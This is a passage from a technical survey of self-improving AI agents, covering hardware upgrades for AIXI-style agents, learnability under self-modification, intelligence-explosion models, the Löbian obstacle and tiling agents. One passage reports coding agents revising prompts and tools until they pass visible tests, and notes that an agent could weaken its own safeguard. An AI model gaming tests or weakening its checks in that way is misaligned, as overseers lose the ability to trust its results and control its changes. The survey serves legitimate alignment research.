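The value of a hardware upgrade depends on how much more reward the agent would get with the better machine. An agent with unlimited computing power would get no more. AIXI's formula, for example, defines an action as the result of a calculation, regardless of how long the calculation takes.

Hutter illustrates this with the travelling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. An agent of this kind that knows all the distances names the shortest tour in its first cycle, because its formula contains a search through every tour. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ tours, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need nearly two years to search them. With 21 cities it would need about 39 years. Either search takes a single cycle in the formula, and Hutter admits that this is no solution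 in practice. A processor 20 times as fast could handle the extra city in the same two years, but the added speed has no value in the theory.

Let V(c) be the best average reward that an agent can get with c computing steps per cycle. If the agent can leave steps unused without penalty, having more of them can't make V smaller. An upgrade from c to c′ steps is worth V(c′) − V(c), minus any reward lost in making the upgrade. AIXI is the limiting case in which c is infinite, so the difference is always zero. Models of unlimited agents are therefore of little use for studying hardware improvement, because such agents have nothing to gain from it. For a limited agent, the gain depends on how quickly V rises with c.

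### What a faster machine does for AIXItl

Hutter's AIXItl, the version of AIXI with limits on program length and running time, is a useful extreme case. Before its first cycle, it goes through all possible proofs up to a certain length and keeps each program for which it finds a proof that the program never overestimates its expected reward. Without this requirement, a program could be chosen just for giving an enormous estimate. AIXItl then discards programs longer than l bits. In every cycle, it runs each remaining program for at most t steps and takes the action proposed by the program with the highest estimate.

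Hutter proves that, judged by these claims, AIXItl does at least as well as any program that fits the limits and has a short enough proof. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* had already explained that a machine taking t steps per cycle would ideally be as good as any other program taking t steps, but that such a machine may not exist. Hutter settled for one that takes about 2ˡ times as long, because there are about 2ˡ programs to run.

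Suppose the machine can carry out 2⁵⁰ steps per cycle, about 10¹⁵, and gives each program 2²⁰ steps, about a million. It can search programs of up to 30 bits. A machine twice as fast can search programs of 31 bits, and one about a thousand times as fast can reach 40. Adding eight bits, the length of one character of text, requires a machine 256 times as fast. Searching programs of 1,000 bits would require a machine about 10²⁹² times as fast as the original.

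The machine could instead use its extra speed to run each program for longer. Hutter notes that many tasks, such as computing the digits of π, have both a short, slow program and a long, quick one. For AIXItl, including a 30-bit program that runs for 2²⁰ steps takes as much computation as including a 40-bit program that runs for 2¹⁰. A longer program is therefore worth searching for only if each extra bit halves the running time.

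The search for proofs usually takes even more computation. If proofs can be up to p bits long, the search takes on the order of p²·2ᵖ steps. With p = 60, that is about as much work as 3.7 million of the cycles above, and p would normally have to be much larger than l. The machine searches only once, but Hutter concedes that this takes more computation than everything else it does over any reasonable lifetime. Some good programs will also have no proof short enough for the machine to find.

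Planning further ahead also takes a lot of computation. In a simpler design, Hutter keeps AIXI's alternating sums and maxima but averages only over short, quick hypotheses. With two possible actions and four possible percepts, looking one cycle further ahead multiplies the work by eight, so the hardware's speed must double three times to do it in the same time. Hutter remarks that a chess program that searched this exhaustively would play very poorly if it had to move in a reasonable time.

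Many tasks benefit much more from speed than this. A robot that tests parts one at a time to find a faulty one can test twice as many per hour with a processor twice as fast, if its arm can keep up. At the other extreme, Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, points out that a machine that already plays checkers perfectly has nothing left to improve.

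| Task | Gain from doubling the speed |
|---|---|
| Testing parts one at a time | Twice as many parts per hour |
| AIXItl's search, with t fixed | One more bit of program length |
| Exhaustive planning with two actions and four percepts | A third of a cycle of extra foresight |
| A game the machine already plays perfectly | None |

A single bit of memory can sharply improve an agent's performance. The robot at the two identical junctions succeeds a quarter of the time by tossing coins. With one reliable bit it would succeed every time, so a second bit would add nothing.

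### Hardware and learning from data

An agent might also want better hardware so that it can learn more. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, ask when an agent that modifies itself can still learn from a limited amount of data. They divide the agent into five parts:

- the rule by which it learns,
- the hypotheses it can express,
- its architecture, or how information flows between its components,
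- its *substrate*, meaning the type of machine and memory it runs on,
- the procedure by which it chooses and approves changes to itself.

The agent makes a change whenever it can prove that the change would immediately raise its utility.

In this framework, a hypothesis is a rule for labelling examples, such as "every number from 40 upwards is a 1, and every smaller number is a 0". It isn't a complete possible world, as it is for a Bayesian predictor. If R(h) is the probability that rule h mislabels a random example, the learner's chosen rule ĥ should satisfy

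$$R(\hat h)\le \inf_{h\in\mathcal H}R(h)+\varepsilon,$$

where 𝓗 is the family of rules available and the infimum is, roughly, the lowest error rate in the family. The family is *learnable* if, for any ε and δ above zero, some number of examples is enough to achieve this with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever distribution the examples come from. For instance, suppose the best rule makes errors 3 per cent of the time, ε is 0.05 and δ is 0.01. With enough examples, the learner will find a rule with an error rate of at most 8 per cent in at least 99 attempts out of 100.

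Whether a family is learnable depends on its *VC dimension*, the largest number of examples that its rules can label in every possible way. Threshold rules like the one above have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single number either label, but a rule that labels 30 as a 1 can't label 50 as a 0. Wang and colleagues' main theorem is that learning remains possible exactly when there is a finite limit on the VC dimension of all the rules the agent could ever reach by modifying itself.

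To see why a limit is necessary, suppose an agent labels points on a line by the sign of a polynomial, and keeps raising the degree because each increase improves the fit. With 1,000 examples, a polynomial of degree 999 can match any labels. A perfect fit is then no evidence that the polynomial will label the next point correctly.

The limit has to apply to the union of all reachable families, as the revised version of the paper emphasises. For example, suppose that every finite set of numbers has its own family, containing a single rule that labels only those numbers as 1. Each family has a VC dimension of zero, but their union can label any finite collection of numbers in every possible way.

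Wang and colleagues prove that moving between machines of equal computational power does not affect learnability. Each machine can simulate the other, so the learner will choose the same rule from the same examples. If 1,000 examples were enough before the change, they are enough afterwards, even if the new machine takes a second where the old one took a year.

By contrast, switching to a machine with a fixed, finite memory can make learning impossible. Wang and colleagues use the threshold rules as their example. Suppose the machine can carry over three bits of memory from training, so it has eight possible states, each of which determines how it labels every number. Each number then has a pattern of eight labels, one for each state. There are only 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns, so at least two of the first 257 numbers must share one.

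If the examples are only those two numbers, in equal proportions, and the threshold is at the larger one, then the two numbers have different correct labels. But the machine gives them the same label in every state, so it is wrong half the time, no matter how many examples it sees. A machine with a larger finite memory has the same problem with larger numbers.

Every physical computer has finite memory, so strictly speaking the result applies to all of them. In practice, its importance depends on how much memory the task needs. Twenty bits can store any threshold up to about a million. If an agent never deals with larger numbers, losing memory does no harm as long as those bits and some working space remain.

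A machine stronger than an ordinary computer, such as one with an oracle, does not affect learnability if the agent can still choose only from the same rules. If the machine makes more rules available, the limit on VC dimension applies to the larger family of rules. A stronger machine can therefore reduce learnability by giving the agent more rules than it can choose between using its data.

These theorems assume that examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, but an embedded agent's actions affect what it observes next. Wang and colleagues also study one kind of change at a time. An agent that acquires more memory will often use it to run a larger model, which changes its hypotheses as well as its substrate. Wang and colleagues accept that the limit must then apply to everything the combined changes can reach. They measure how many examples a learner needs and leave out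 its running time, which also matters to an embedded agent.

The most serious omission is running time, because a better processor mainly provides speed. Suppose an agent has an hour to learn before it must act, and its processor can handle 1,000 examples in that time. A processor twice as fast can handle 2,000. The upper bound on the gap between the learner's rule and the best one is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of examples, so a bound of 10 percentage points would fall to about 7. The agent still needs the same number of examples to reach a given accuracy, but it makes better decisions at the end of the hour.

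Wang and colleagues also propose a safeguard for agents that modify themselves. The agent accepts a change only if it lowers the error on a separate set of examples by a sufficient margin and keeps the new rules within a family of limited VC dimension, fixed in advance. With high probability, each accepted change lowers the true error rate by at least some amount τ. If the error starts at 30 per cent, the lowest possible error is 10 per cent and τ is 2 percentage points, the agent can accept at most ten changes.

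The guarantee fails if the agent can weaken the safeguard. An embedded agent's safeguard is stored in the same machine as everything else, so some part of the machine still needs protection, as with hardened AIXI.

Wang and colleagues find a similar pattern in current AI coding agents, which may revise their prompts, tools and memories until they pass a visible set of tests. Each revision can look worthwhile even as the range of programs the agent might produce grows faster than the evidence for choosing between them. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies this reasoning to safety. Developers correct AI systems by training them on human feedback, written principles and simulated attacks, and the paper treats all of these as signals that a system must learn from. If self-modification expands the agent's set of hypotheses without limit, a finite amount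 of correction may no longer carry over to new situations. This is a worst-case argument, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large models often perform far better on new examples than worst-case theory predicts. They add, however, that a fixed large model is safer in this respect than one that keeps enlarging itself.

### Reinvesting the gains

An agent can use a better machine to design a still better one. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) argues that whether this happens depends on the returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much further an agent can improve itself by using the thinking it has already improved.

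Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. If k is the average number of new neutrons that each one leads to, the reaction dies out when k is below 1 and grows when k is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because the reaction depended on the roughly 0.6 per cent of neutrons that were released late. Without them, k would have been only 0.9946. If the neutrons released immediately had given a k of 1.0006 on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that intelligence must behave like uranium, but the example shows that growth depends on how soon returns arrive as well as how large they are. An agent that can rent existing computers gets its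 returns much sooner than one that must first build a chip factory.

He contrasts three views of what would happen. In the most pessimistic view, performance grows only with the logarithm of effort, because the number of possibilities to search grows exponentially and the easy improvements run out. A million units of work might then improve performance by log₂ 1,000,000, or about 19.93 units, and reinvesting those units would add only about 0.00003 more. Faster chips would accomplish so little that manufacturers would have no reason to build new factories.

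On another view, which Yudkowsky associates with the economist Robin Hanson, AI would speed up growth gradually. The world economy has long grown roughly exponentially by reinvesting its discoveries, and any single AI would contribute only a small part of total progress. Hanson himself predicted that the economy would eventually double every one to twelve months, which would still be an enormous change.

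Yudkowsky defends the possibility of an intelligence explosion. People have reinvested the gains from agriculture, science and computers, but could not use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could make equivalent changes to itself, so past economic growth may be a poor guide to how fast it would improve. He also argues that human evolution did not need exponentially more time for each major gain in intelligence, though he calls his short version of this argument "incredibly oversimplified". Even if he is right, evolution is only indirect evidence of what an engineer could do with a processor.

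In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three ways AI might improve itself: writing better AI software, designing better chips, and building more chips with the help of robots. They measure progress in *effective compute*, computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. Progress accelerates if doubling the work put into a process more than doubles its output, because the next doubling then takes less time than the last.

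| Process | Main delay | Chance that it would accelerate on its own | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | About 10¹² times |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | 65% | About 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | About 10⁵ times on Earth |

Davidson and colleagues call these numbers very rough and exclude obstacles such as regulation and war. For chip technology, they cite evidence that each past doubling of computer hardware research led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar, although they expect lower returns in future. For chip production, they reason that twice as many robots can build robots twice as fast. Mining might become harder as resources run out, but they note that innovation has more than made up for this in the past. They give a 90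 per cent chance that all three processes together would accelerate.

The process most likely to accelerate is also the slowest to begin. Davidson and colleagues therefore consider it fairly plausible that the software process could run for a time and then stall until new factories are ready. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, Davidson's central estimate was that the software process would compress three years of AI progress, and possibly as many as ten, into one year.

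### Fixed and growing hardware compared

A small model shows how returns and delays interact. Suppose an agent improves its software in rounds, and each round doubles the total amount of research it has ever done. Each doubling of research makes the software 2ʳ times as efficient, so that the agent does research 2ʳ times as fast on the same hardware. The hardware also grows by a factor of g between rounds. If the first round takes 12 months, the research in round n takes

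$$12\left(\frac{2^{\,1-r}}{g}\right)^{n-1}$$

months. The 2 appears because every round needs twice as much research as the one before. Rounds get shorter if r + log₂ g is greater than 1.

On fixed hardware, g is 1, so progress accelerates only if r is above 1. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 for r in AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so the evidence doesn't settle whether r is above 1. If the hardware grows by half between rounds, log₂ g is about 0.585, and progress accelerates for any r above 0.415, which includes nearly all of that range.

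But new hardware takes time to install. Suppose r is 0.7 and each expansion stops research for six months. The table shows how many months have passed by the end of each round.

| Round | Fixed hardware | Growing hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 26.8 | 27.8 |
| 3 | 45.0 | 41.9 |
| 4 | 67.4 | 54.6 |
| 5 | 94.9 | 66.0 |

The agent that expands its hardware is behind after two rounds but well ahead after five. By then, both agents' software is about 11 times as efficient as it was originally, and the expanding agent runs on about five times as much hardware. However, its rounds can never be shorter than the six months it takes to install new equipment, while an agent with fixed hardware and an r above 1 could keep shortening its rounds.

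With r at 1.2, the agent with fixed hardware finishes five rounds in about 46 months, and the one that keeps stopping to expand takes about 51. It then makes sense to improve the software first and buy hardware later, when software improvements become harder to find. Davidson and colleagues expect developers to follow the same order, starting with whatever has the shortest delays. An agent could also avoid the wait by trading for time on someone else's computers.

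The model assumes that installations always succeed, that r stays constant, and that research depends only on thinking speed. But a faster processor won't shorten experiments that must wait for a chemical reaction or a harvest.

### Limits on improvement

Yampolskiy does not count buying more hardware as recursive self-improvement. He argues that an agent that buys extra memory becomes more capable but no better at improving itself. To qualify, it would have to design a faster kind of memory. In the model above, however, bought hardware shortens every later round of research, which suggests that the distinction is less clear. Buying and designing do still differ, because purchases stop helping once the agent has bought everything on the market, while new designs can keep bringing gains.

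Recursive self-improvement can also stop quickly. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that makes other programs run faster and is applied to its own code. The first pass might speed it up by 20 per cent and the second by another 3 per cent, for a total gain of about 24 per cent. After a few more passes, it would find nothing left to change.

The speed of light, quantum noise and the supply of energy and matter also limit how much a computer can do. Yampolskiy doesn't put numbers on these limits, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that chips could become about a million times better before reaching Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that ordinary, irreversible computing requires. Chip production could grow by a factor of 10⁵ on Earth and by another 10⁹ if it could use all of the sun's energy. Together that makes 10²⁰ times as much computing power, or about 66 doublings. With that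 increase, the robot that tests parts could test 10²⁰ times as many, but AIXItl could search programs only 66 bits longer, which is about eight characters of text.

No amount of hardware lets a computer solve certain problems, such as deciding for every program whether it will ever stop. Yampolskiy also argues that for problems that take impractically long to solve exactly, better approximate solutions will come from more hardware, not from greater intelligence. This seems too strong, since a better method can also find a better approximation on the same machine.

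Yampolskiy reports another limit, from Matt Mahoney, who considered a program that writes an improved program, which writes another, and so on. Anyone who has the first program and the number n can recreate the nth by running the sequence. The nth program therefore contains at most about log₂ n bits of information that the first did not, or 20 bits after a million rewrites. Yampolskiy concludes that such systems could gain very little knowledge in practice. But Mahoney's programs receive no outside data, whereas an embedded agent can learn by observing the world. A later program can also be much faster or more useful than the first while containing little new information. For example, a table of the first billion primes contains hardly any more information than the short program that prints it, but it saves an agent from computing them again.

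Extra memory doesn't let an agent store a complete model of itself. Yampolskiy points out that the model would also have to describe the added memory. An agent that only wants a faster processor may not need such a model, because it can compare its current processor with the new one on the same tasks.

Yampolskiy sketches a proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program can't solve a certain problem, but rewrites itself into one that can. The rewriting was a step in solving the problem, so the original program could solve it, which contradicts the assumption. The argument works only if "can solve" means "could solve eventually, by any route". Better hardware changes what an agent can solve in the time it has. If a problem would take the present machine 50 years, the agent might spend one year building a machine 100 times as fast, which would solve the problem in six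 months. The agent could already solve the problem in Yampolskiy's sense, but building the new machine saves it more than 48 years.

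## Can an agent prove that its upgraded self will act well?

A machine 100 times as fast is worth building only if the agent running on it uses the speed well. An agent that plans many upgrades needs to be very sure that each one is safe. If each has a 99.9 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that a thousand in a row are all safe is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If the risk from each is one in a million, the chance that all thousand are safe rises to about 99.9 per cent. Tests rarely give that much confidence in an upgrade, but a proof about the new agent's code might. Fallenstein and Soares think self-improving machines will probably use some form of formal logic whenever they need to be that certain about a later version's code.

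A successor is useful because it will think of things that the present agent can't, so the present agent can't work out in advance everything the successor will do. The problem of trusting it anyway is called *Vingean reflection*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about how hard it is to predict what greater intelligences would do. MIRI's *New report* (2015) describes the aim as an agent reasoning reliably about its future versions, even if they are far more intelligent. Similarly, a weak chess player can be confident that a strong program will win without being able to predict its moves.

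### Acting only on proof

In Fallenstein and Soares's model, an agent makes one observation o and takes one action a. A function EU(o, a), with values from 0 to 1, gives the expected utility of that action. The agent can reason about the function's definition but doesn't need to be able to calculate its values. An action includes both what the agent does in the world, such as moving a robot's arm, and the internal state it leaves itself in. Rewriting its own code is therefore an action, and so is leaving the code unchanged.

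The agent has a fallback policy that supplies a default action for each observation, which might be to do nothing. It also has a suggester, an intelligent component that its designers don't fully trust. The suggester may propose a different action, but it must supply a proof, in some formal theory T, that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. A simple verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the suggested action. Otherwise it takes the default.

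If everything that T proves is true, this agent never does worse than its default action, because it either takes that action or has a proof that its chosen action is at least as good.

Now suppose the suggested action is an upgrade, after which the agent will follow a new policy π′. Fallenstein and Soares write the value of the upgrade as

$$EU(o,a)=P'(*)\,EU'_*+\sum_{o'}P'(o')\,EU'\bigl(o',\pi'(o')\bigr).$$

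P′(o′) is the probability that the next observation will be o′, and EU′ is the expected utility of the successor's action. The asterisk stands for the possibility that the agent will no longer make an observation and then carry out the policy's action, for instance because its hardware fails. EU′₍*₎ is the expected utility in that case.

For example, suppose a robot's default is to keep its current processor, which is worth 0.60. An upgrade has a 10 per cent chance of wrecking the robot, which is worth 0. Otherwise, the robot is equally likely to end up in either of two rooms, where its successor's default actions are worth 0.7 and 0.8 respectively. If the successor took only default actions, the upgrade would be worth 0.45 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.675. To approve the upgrade, the robot only needs to prove that its successor will never choose anything worse than those defaults.

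If the successor has the same design, the earlier argument ought to provide this proof. By examining the successor's code, the robot can prove that in each room the successor will either take the default action or have a proof, in its own theory T′, that its action is at least as good. But the robot must then get from "the successor has a proof" to "the successor is right". For this, T needs to prove

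$$\Box_{T'}\,\varphi\to\varphi$$

for every statement φ on which the successor might act, where □ with the subscript T′ means "there is a proof in T′ of".

### The Löbian obstacle

In the simplest plan, the successor keeps the same theory, so T′ is T. By Löb's theorem, T can then prove "if φ is provable, then φ" only if it proves φ. The robot needs this conditional for every action in both rooms, where φ is the statement that taking that action in that room is at least as good as the default. T would therefore have to prove that every action, even driving into a wall, is at least as good as the default. Fallenstein and Soares point out that this would make the successor's default the worst possible policy.

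If the designers added an axiom to T saying that whatever T proves is true, T would become inconsistent, because it would then prove its own consistency, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent T can't do that. An inconsistent T would prove every statement, including that driving into the wall is the best action.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent *tiles* if it builds successors that share its important properties, and those successors do the same, like identical tiles covering a floor. As LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains, an agent that reasons by proof would trust its successors if it could prove that their conclusions will be true. The Löbian obstacle is that it cannot prove this.

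If the successor's proof already existed, the agent could verify it and draw the conclusion for itself. The obstacle applies to proofs that nobody has found yet, which are the main reason to build a successor that is better at finding proofs.

Even a faster processor that runs the same program can raise the problem. Suppose the present machine can check a million proofs before it must act, and the new one can check two million. The second million may include proofs in favour of rewrites that the old machine would never have considered. The agent believes that those rewrites would be good, but it can't prove this in general without assuming that its theory is sound. The problem wouldn't arise if the agent used the extra speed only to search more chess moves, since it might be able to prove directly that searching longer improves its play. Better hardware is hardest to approve when the agent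 will use it to choose its next upgrade, as recursive self-improvement requires.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machines have the same problem. Fallenstein and Soares treat a Gödel machine as a suggester and a verifier, with remaining a Gödel machine as the fallback. The machine can't prove that a successor with the same theory will reason soundly, so it can justify only successors with weaker theories.

Another problem is that a Gödel machine must prove that a rewrite is strictly better than carrying on as it is, but it can't rule out that its own theory is inconsistent. If the theory is inconsistent, the machine could later prove anything, and its suggester might happen to propose the best possible policy with a valid but worthless proof. Since the machine can't rule this out, it can't prove that any rewrite would do strictly better than staying the same. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem still applies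 to any rewrite the machine makes, but the machine may never be able to justify the most natural rewrites.

### The procrastination paradox

An agent that simply assumes its successor's proofs are correct can go wrong, as Fallenstein and Soares show with a simple example, the *procrastination paradox*. An agent wants someone to press a certain button at some point, and doesn't care when. Each day it can either press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it will be in exactly the same situation the next day, with the same code.

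On Monday the agent considers leaving the button alone. It reasons that on Tuesday its later self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed even if it waits. If the agent trusts that proof, it concludes that the button will get pressed in both cases, so it sees no harm in waiting. It reasons the same way and waits again every day after that, so the button never gets pressed.

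In the formal version, pressing is the default action and has a utility of 1. Waiting is worth whatever the next version's action is worth. The next version either takes the default, worth 1, or has a proof that waiting is worth at least as much. Given the trust axiom, the agent can therefore prove that waiting is worth at least 1, so its verifier accepts the suggestion to wait.

The paradox depends on the agent losing nothing by waiting and having no deadline. If each day's delay reduced the button's value by a tenth, waiting would be worth at most 0.9, and the agent could not use this argument to justify it. If Friday were the last chance to press the button, the agent on Friday could not rely on a later self to press it.

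If both versions of the agent use ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, with no added trust axiom, Monday's agent can't prove that Tuesday's proofs will be correct. It therefore can't justify waiting, so it takes the default action and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle is how an agent using ZFC avoids the procrastination paradox. But the same lack of trust stops an agent from adopting an obviously safe rewrite of itself. A good theory of self-improvement would have to permit the rewrite without permitting endless delay.

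The informal argument about the button requires only an agent with enough trust in its later reasoning. It doesn't use Löb's theorem or any particular kind of proof, so Fallenstein and Soares expect similar problems in systems that don't use formal logic.

### Chains of theories

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discussed a partial solution that gives the successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ with added axioms saying that whatever Tₙ proves is true. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent a theory from proving that a weaker one is sound, so an agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. These theories are all consistent if a very large kind of infinite set exists, which set theorists commonly assume.

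The agent can rewrite itself this way seven times. After that it uses T₀ and has no weaker theory in the chain to give a successor. Its designers could start it with T₁₀₀₀, but an agent that made one small improvement a day would use up the chain in under three years. The final agent might be far more intelligent than the first but still unable to justify any change to its code.

The limit does help in the button example. An agent that starts with T₇ can leave the button for its successor seven times. On the eighth day it is using T₀, so it can no longer justify waiting and presses the button.

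Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of theories in which an agent using any one theory can trust the next. An agent that uses T₀ can approve a successor that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₂, and so on forever. Each theory is weaker than the one before it, in the sense that the earlier theory proves the later one consistent. All the theories are sound, meaning they prove only true statements.

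In exchange, the trust covers only statements of the form "for every number ℓ, ψ(ℓ)", where a program can check each case. For example, ψ(ℓ) could be "the AI does not destroy the world up to time ℓ", if a program can simulate the world. If a statement of this form is false, some particular ℓ shows that it is. The trust does not cover "the button will get pressed eventually", because even after a million days without a press, someone might press the button the next day.

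Fallenstein and Soares show that comparisons of expected utility can also take the required form if the agent gives less weight to the distant future. Let uₜ be the expected utility at step t if the agent accepts a suggestion, and vₜ if it uses its fallback. All of these values are between 0 and 1, and the weights γₜ have a finite sum. The suggestion is at least as good as the fallback exactly when

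$$\sum_{t=0}^{m}\gamma_t u_t+\sum_{t>m}\gamma_t\;\ge\;\sum_{t=0}^{n}\gamma_t v_t\qquad\text{for all } m \text{ and } n.$$

The left side is the suggestion's value up to step m, plus the most it could add afterwards. Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the suggestion is worth 0.5 in total while the fallback is worth 0.6. After ten steps, the remaining weight is about 0.001. The left side is then at most 0.501 and the right side is at least 0.599, so ten steps are enough to expose a false claim.

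This solution is much better than the seven rewrites, because it lets an agent with suitable goals keep improving indefinitely. Fallenstein and Soares still consider the general problem open. Goals without a time preference, like the one in the button example, don't fit the required form.

Putting such ideas into practice has also been difficult. Creighton (2019), in *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, interviewed the AI safety researcher Ramana Kumar about a related approach called *model polymorphism*. The agent proves that an action is safe for some number of further steps, rather than for all future time, and the proof doesn't depend on what that number is. Kumar's team tried to build such an agent in the simulated world Botworld and to verify it with a program that checks mathematical proofs. They built much of the groundwork, but Kumar described proving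 a theorem about several steps of self-reflection as a massive undertaking.

### Probabilities in place of proofs

People often trust their future judgement without being able to prove that it will be right. An agent might do the same by assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz showed that a system of probabilities can describe itself almost perfectly without contradiction. If the system gives a statement a probability strictly between two numbers a and b, it is certain that the probability is between a and b. It gives the sentence "the probability of this sentence is below 1/2" a probability of exactly 1/2 but can't establish that the value is exact, much as a reflective oracle answers at random when a fixed answer would be contradictory.

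However, no computer can carry out this scheme, and Fallenstein found that it leads to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as in proof-based systems. Replacing certainty with probability therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will trust its later self the right amount.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes how a computer could, in principle, assign probabilities to mathematical statements. A *logical inductor* treats these probabilities as prices in a market where traders bet on the statements, and adjusts them so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport explain that a traditional test of rationality assumes a bookmaker who knows every logical consequence of the agent's beliefs. This is unfair to an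 agent that hasn't had time to work them all out, so logical induction requires only that the agent's beliefs not be easily exploitable.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors come to trust their future beliefs. Suppose an inductor assigns a 60 per cent chance that, after another year of calculation, it will give a difficult statement a probability above 0.9. Conditional on this happening, it now gives the statement a probability of at least about 0.9, so its overall probability for the statement should now be at least about 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The theorem leaves a small margin around the threshold so that sentences about the inductor's own probabilities can't create a contradiction.

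This is closer to ordinary self-confidence than anything in the proof-based models. But the theorem holds only in the limit, so it gives no date by which the inductor will trust itself, and Demski and colleagues point out that the inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The theorem also concerns what the same inductor will believe after more calculation, not what a redesigned successor will believe. Kumar thought logical inductors might offer a satisfying solution, but trusting later beliefs is only one part of choosing a successor.

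### Agents with no wish to change

Demski and colleagues study whether an agent would *want* to change itself. In their definition, an agent at one moment of decision trusts the agent at another if it would not prefer to modify that agent, given the opportunity. A property tiles if earlier versions of the agent trust later ones to keep it. This definition of trust can also apply to a person deciding whether to trust an AI, or to an AI that is content to let people alter it.

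Some agents do have a reason to change. In a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay can expect to gain ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, while one that would refuse can expect nothing. But once the coin has landed heads, an agent that judges actions by their effects sees only a loss of $10 and refuses. Given the chance before the toss, such an agent would therefore rewrite itself into one that pays.

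*Updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids this conflict. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in, so it pays without having to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues prove that one version of UDT, which chooses a complete plan for every situation in a single calculation, never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its rewards depend only on its outward behaviour. This is because for every plan that involves self-modification, another plan produces the same behaviour without it. But this agent makes all its decisions at once, so it never has to trust a later self whose reasoning it doesn't know.

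The original version of UDT chooses each action separately, which is more realistic but can lead to poor coordination. Suppose an agent chooses between a green button and a red one, forgets its choice, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it believes that its other choice is red with probability q, the expected payoff is $5q for red and $10(1 − q) for green. Red is better whenever q is above 2/3, even though two green choices would earn twice as much as two red ones. An agent that chooses red for this reason would benefit from modifying itself.

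Demski and colleagues prove that this version doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself either, given several assumptions that rule out such traps. The agent doesn't need to know what it will choose later, only that it will choose by the same rule. But one of the assumptions is that the agent values its unknown future choice at least as highly as if it had already found the best action. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing what the move is, and admit that the assumption almost defeats the purpose of a result about Vingean reflection.

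*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes this assumption by letting the agent's estimate be slightly too low. The error carries over without growing, so if the agent undervalues its future choice by up to 0.02, no self-modification can look better than the alternatives by more than 0.02. For the agent to trust itself fully in the long run, the error must shrink to zero as it learns, for all the modifications it might consider. The calculation doesn't show whether a realistic agent would learn this well.

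### What hardware adds

A proof about a program describes what happens when a machine runs it correctly. If radiation flips a bit in the processor, the proof is still valid, but it no longer describes what the machine is doing. Fallenstein and Soares's model covers this case with a probability, P′(*), which they describe as the chance that the boundary between agent and environment is about to break down.

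In the robot example, if p is the probability of a breakdown and a broken robot is worth nothing, the upgrade is worth at least 0.75(1 − p), so the robot should accept it only if p is at most 0.2. If a broken robot could still do a little useful work and were worth 0.3, the limit would rise to one third. These facts about the hardware can change the decision even though the proof that the successor's software is safe stays the same.

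No analysis of the successor's code can supply those facts. The robot has to learn p from engineering tests or from experience with similar machines, and its designers have to put that knowledge into the definition of EU. If they write p = 0.1 when the true value is 0.4, the robot will find a valid proof in favour of an upgrade that is actually worth only 0.45. A failure might also corrupt the verifier while it checks a proof, and the agent could then accept an action that the theory doesn't support. The model represents all of these dangers with one probability and one value, so it doesn't show how to reduce them.

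Demski and colleagues leave hardware out, saying its details don't matter as long as it runs the software faithfully. Their formalism also assumes every self-modification will work, and they consider it unfair for the world to reward or punish an agent for how it thinks, such as for the type of processor it uses. These assumptions make sense for studying whether a decision rule approves of itself, but they exclude cases like the Heating Up game and Botworld's trader, which can give an agent a strong reason to modify itself.

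The theorems also assume that the agent always finds the best action according to its beliefs, so it has little use for a faster processor, like AIXI. If we prove that such an agent doesn't want to change itself, we therefore learn little about an agent with limited computing power, which should want to change its processor but keep its goals and its way of making decisions.

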